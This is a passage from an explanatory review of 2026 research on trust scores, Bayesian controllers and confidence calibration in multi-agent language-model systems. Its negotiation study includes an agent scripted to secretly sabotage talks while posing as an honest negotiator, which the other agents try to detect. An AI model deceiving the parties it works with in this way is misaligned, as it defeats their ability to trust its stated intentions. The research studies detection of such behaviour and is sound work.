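In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues studied agents that had to form their own estimates of trust before using them. The agents negotiate rather than allocate tasks, and "trust" is a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably and honestly a party bargains, not the probability that it will complete a task. The study is still relevant to task allocation because it measures how good the agents' estimates are separately from how much those estimates improve the outcome.

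Five parties negotiate over a project with five issues, such as budget and location. Each issue has four options, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party privately scores every deal out of 100 and has a minimum score, which it receives if the talks fail. The parties take turns proposing deals, and the first deal that four of the five accept becomes final. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, the talks fail. One party secretly wants the talks to fail but pretends to be an ordinary negotiator. Every game has at least seven deals that meet the minimums of all four honest parties, who can pass a deal without the fifth party's vote.

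The same parties play 20 games in a row. They carry no transcripts from one game to the next, only their trust scores, which all start at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating the scores:

- In the beta method, the language model counts good and bad behaviour, and a program turns the counts into a score with a version of the beta reputation system.
- In the rubric method, the model scores each party on five measures, such as how often its vote sank a deal that failed by one vote, and chooses how much each measure counts.
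- In the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria.

In the main setting, two of the honest parties were hard bargainers and two were pragmatic. By the fifth game, honest agents scored the obstructor below every other party in 82.5–100% of their assessments. No method was best for both of the models Sarker and colleagues focused on. Over all 20 games, the free-form method identified the obstructor about 98% of the time with Gemini-2.5-Flash but 75–89% with Grok-4.1-Fast. The rubric did better with Grok than with Gemini, and the beta method stayed above 89% with both.

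#### From trust to agreement

Some agents saw only their scores and a short definition of trust. Others also received guidance on using the scores when they voted and made proposals. The share of games that ended in a deal was:

| Model and method | Two hard bargainers, scores only | Two hard bargainers, with guidance | One hard bargainer, scores only | One hard bargainer, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
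| Grok, beta | 45.5% | 50.5% | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| Grok, rubric | 41.0% | 52.0% | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| Grok, free-form | 46.5% | 53.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini, beta | 53.0% | 50.5% | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemini, rubric | 48.5% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini, free-form | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

Without trust scores, Grok agents reached a deal in 45.5% of games with one hard bargainer and 41.5% of games with two. Gemini agents reached a deal in 36.5% and 47.0% of these games, respectively. Scores alone never produced a statistically clear improvement. With guidance, agreement among Grok agents rose by up to 23 percentage points. Agreement among Gemini agents rose by at most 16 points, and the guidance itself made little difference to them.

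Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of these scores the trust-agreement gap:

*gap = best agreement rate the model could reach with the same trust scores − actual agreement rate*

The best rate is the highest that any instruction about using the scores could achieve. Nobody can try every instruction, but if one raises the agreement rate, the gap between the best rate and the rate without guidance is at least as large as that increase. The researchers therefore replayed the games with guidance, using the scores that Grok agents had formed without it. In the setting with one hard bargainer, agreement under the beta method rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. Part of this increase reflects a low starting point, because agents with unexplained scores agreed less often than agents with no scores. In the setting with two hard bargainers, the increases were 3.5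 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

To check whether the guidance helped even without good scores, the researchers gave guided agents uninformative scores. With one hard bargainer, Grok agents agreed in 49.0% of games when every score was fixed at 0.5 and in 55.5% when the scores were random. The two best methods reached 68.5%, so accurate scores did help, but the rubric's 58.0% is only 2.5 percentage points above the result with random scores.

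#### Why accurate scores didn't help

A deal can pass with one rejection but not two, and the obstructor usually rejects it. If one honest party also holds out for better terms, the deal fails, even when it would have suited all four honest parties. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of the failed games among Gemini agents with trust scores, and in up to 48% of those among Grok agents. The party holding out had usually identified the obstructor, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the result.

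Suppose a hard bargainer receives 62 if the talks fail, has an offer worth 70, and hopes for one worth 80. If its vote is decisive, rejecting the offer makes sense only if the chance of getting the better deal is above (70 − 62) / (80 − 62), or about 44%. Knowing that one party will reject everything should lower the bargainer's estimate of that chance, because every later deal will then need the votes of all the honest parties. The bargainer has to work this out itself, because the trust score doesn't include it.

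The guidance nearly stated the strategy by telling agents that a party whose votes never match its words may be impossible to win over, and that they should then satisfy all the others. The gain therefore shows that Grok agents could follow the strategy when given it, but not that they could have worked it out from the scores. Gemini agents ignored or set aside their trust scores in 74–94% of the votes that failed because an honest party held out.

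The hard bargainers were also instructed to reject deals that barely exceeded their minimum, so some failures reflect their role more than poor use of trust. The study has only one obstructor per game, and its main results come from two models that had room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal in about 95% of games without trust scores.

### Letting a program make the decision

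If a model can make a good estimate and still choose badly, another part of the system could make the choice. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that orchestrators should act on explicit probabilities. The language models would only supply evidence to a separate controller, which would use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of whatever matters for the decision and then choose the action with the highest expected value.

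Their main example is a system that writes a Python function. One agent writes the code, others look for similar examples or safety problems, and a test program checks the result. The controller wants to know whether the code will pass all the tests. After each message, it updates its belief in both outcomes, pass and fail, much as the carpenter updated its beliefs about the electricians:

*new belief ∝ old belief × (chance of this message given the outcome)ᵅ*

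The new element is the exponent *α*, a reliability weight. When *α* is 1, the message has its full effect, and lower values reduce that effect.

The paper gives no numbers, so this example uses hypothetical ones to illustrate the rule. The code has an even chance of being correct, and a reviewing agent approves 90% of correct code and 30% of faulty code. If the agent approves, the belief that the code is correct rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If a second reviewer with the same approval rates also approves, the belief rises to 0.90. But if both reviewers run on the same model and always agree, the second approval adds no information, and the belief should stay at 0.75. Setting *α* to 0.5 for each reviewer gives exactly this result.

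The controller then compares the expected value of each action. Suppose correct code is worth 100 once it has passed the full tests, which cost 60 to run. If the code has a 0.5 chance of being correct, testing would lose 10 on average, so the controller should stop. If it gets a review first, the reviewer approves the code 60% of the time. Approval raises the chance that the code is correct to 0.75, which makes testing worth 75 − 60 = 15. If the reviewer rejects the code, the controller stops. The review is therefore worth 0.6 × 15 = 9, and the controller should buy it if it costs less than that. If the code had a 0.9 chance of being correct from the start, the same review would be worth only 0.6. A controller that makes this calculation would not buy the worthless tests that Gemini and Sonnet bought.

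Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting the reliability weights from each agent's past predictions. They penalise each prediction more heavily the less probability the agent gave to what happened. They then add up each agent's penalties and give more weight to agents with lower totals. As written, this formula favours agents that the orchestrator has rarely asked. An agent that gives the true outcome a 90% probability 100 times has a total penalty of about 10.5, while one that gives it 50% five times has a total of only 3.5. Using the average penalty would avoid this.

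The controller would choose among agents in a similar way. It would learn from results how likely each agent is to succeed at each kind of task, and would sometimes try an unfamiliar agent.

### When explicit probabilities pay off

In *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested the coding proposal with six language models on nine sets of programming tasks. The controller could check the code's syntax, run the public tests where these existed, or have a small language model review the code. It could also have the code rewritten, run the full tests, or stop. A correct solution was worth 100. When the full tests cost 90, running them was worthwhile only if the code had more than a 90% chance of being correct. When they cost 5, the threshold was 5%.

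The controller helped most when the full tests took a lot of resources, the code was unlikely to be correct at first, and the lighter checks were informative but imperfect. Simple rules did better when the full tests took few resources, the code was probably correct already, or the public tests almost conclusively showed whether it was correct. In those cases, a better estimate rarely changes the decision. *Position* acknowledges that prompts and fixed workflows work well for short tasks with little at stake, and that there is little evidence that a lack of explicit probabilities is what limits current systems.

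Chu and Huang's results support one part of the proposal. Including probabilities in the prompt helped only a little, whereas a program that calculated the best action from the stated rules would make every decision correctly, because the researchers used that calculation to define the right answers. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found that Qwen chose peers well only after a calculator did the arithmetic. For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, however, a controller could have corrected at most ten of 972 decisions.

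The proposal would be harder to apply in the negotiation study. Under the beta method, a program already calculated the trust scores, yet Grok agents did no better until they received guidance. A controller would also have to make the decision, so it would need the probability that each party accepts a particular deal, which a general trust score doesn't provide. Someone would have to build a model of how the parties vote, which is a much larger task than keeping a score.

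### Getting probabilities that are accurate enough

A controller can make bad decisions if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose the reviewer in the coding example approves 70% of faulty code, but the controller's estimate is 30%. After an approval, the true chance that the code is correct is 0.56, not 0.75. The controller runs the tests because it calculates an average gain of 15, but the actual result is an average loss of about 4. If the review costs 2, the whole plan loses 5 on average, so the controller would have done better to stop before the review.

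The reviewer's approval rates have to be estimated from past cases in which someone knows whether the code was correct. If the reviewer approved six of twenty faulty programs, the estimated approval rate for faulty code is 30%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%. An approval should then raise the belief that the code is correct to somewhere between 0.64 and 0.90. If running the tests costs 80, it is the right choice for some beliefs in that range and the wrong choice for others. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that labelled cases take a lot of work to collect for agents, since each one requires a full run and often a human judgement. It proposes a small model that converts features of a run into a probability of success, and reports that this model can be reused on new kinds of task without retraining.

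Asking the agents to estimate their own chances of success would take less effort, but these estimates tend to be overconfident, and *Position* recommends correcting them against real results before use. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), earlier work on training models to give accurate confidence dealt with single answers, not with success on a long task.

A model's confidence is also a weaker guide to success midway through a task than at the end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long web searches and other research questions. They measured how often a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The figure was 85% at the end of a run but about 60% halfway through, and no other signal they tried at the halfway point did better.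 One reason is that agents often abandon a line of search and start another, as they did in 87% of runs on one set of questions, so early confidence may refer to a search that the agent later drops.

An orchestrator therefore has little basis for taking a research task away from an agent halfway through. In the experiments by Li, Yu and colleagues, letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to try again worked better. But the 85% shows only that the confidence ranks runs fairly well. A controller that weighs the downsides of each option also needs the actual success rate of runs with a stated confidence of 80%, which can be estimated only from runs whose results someone has checked.
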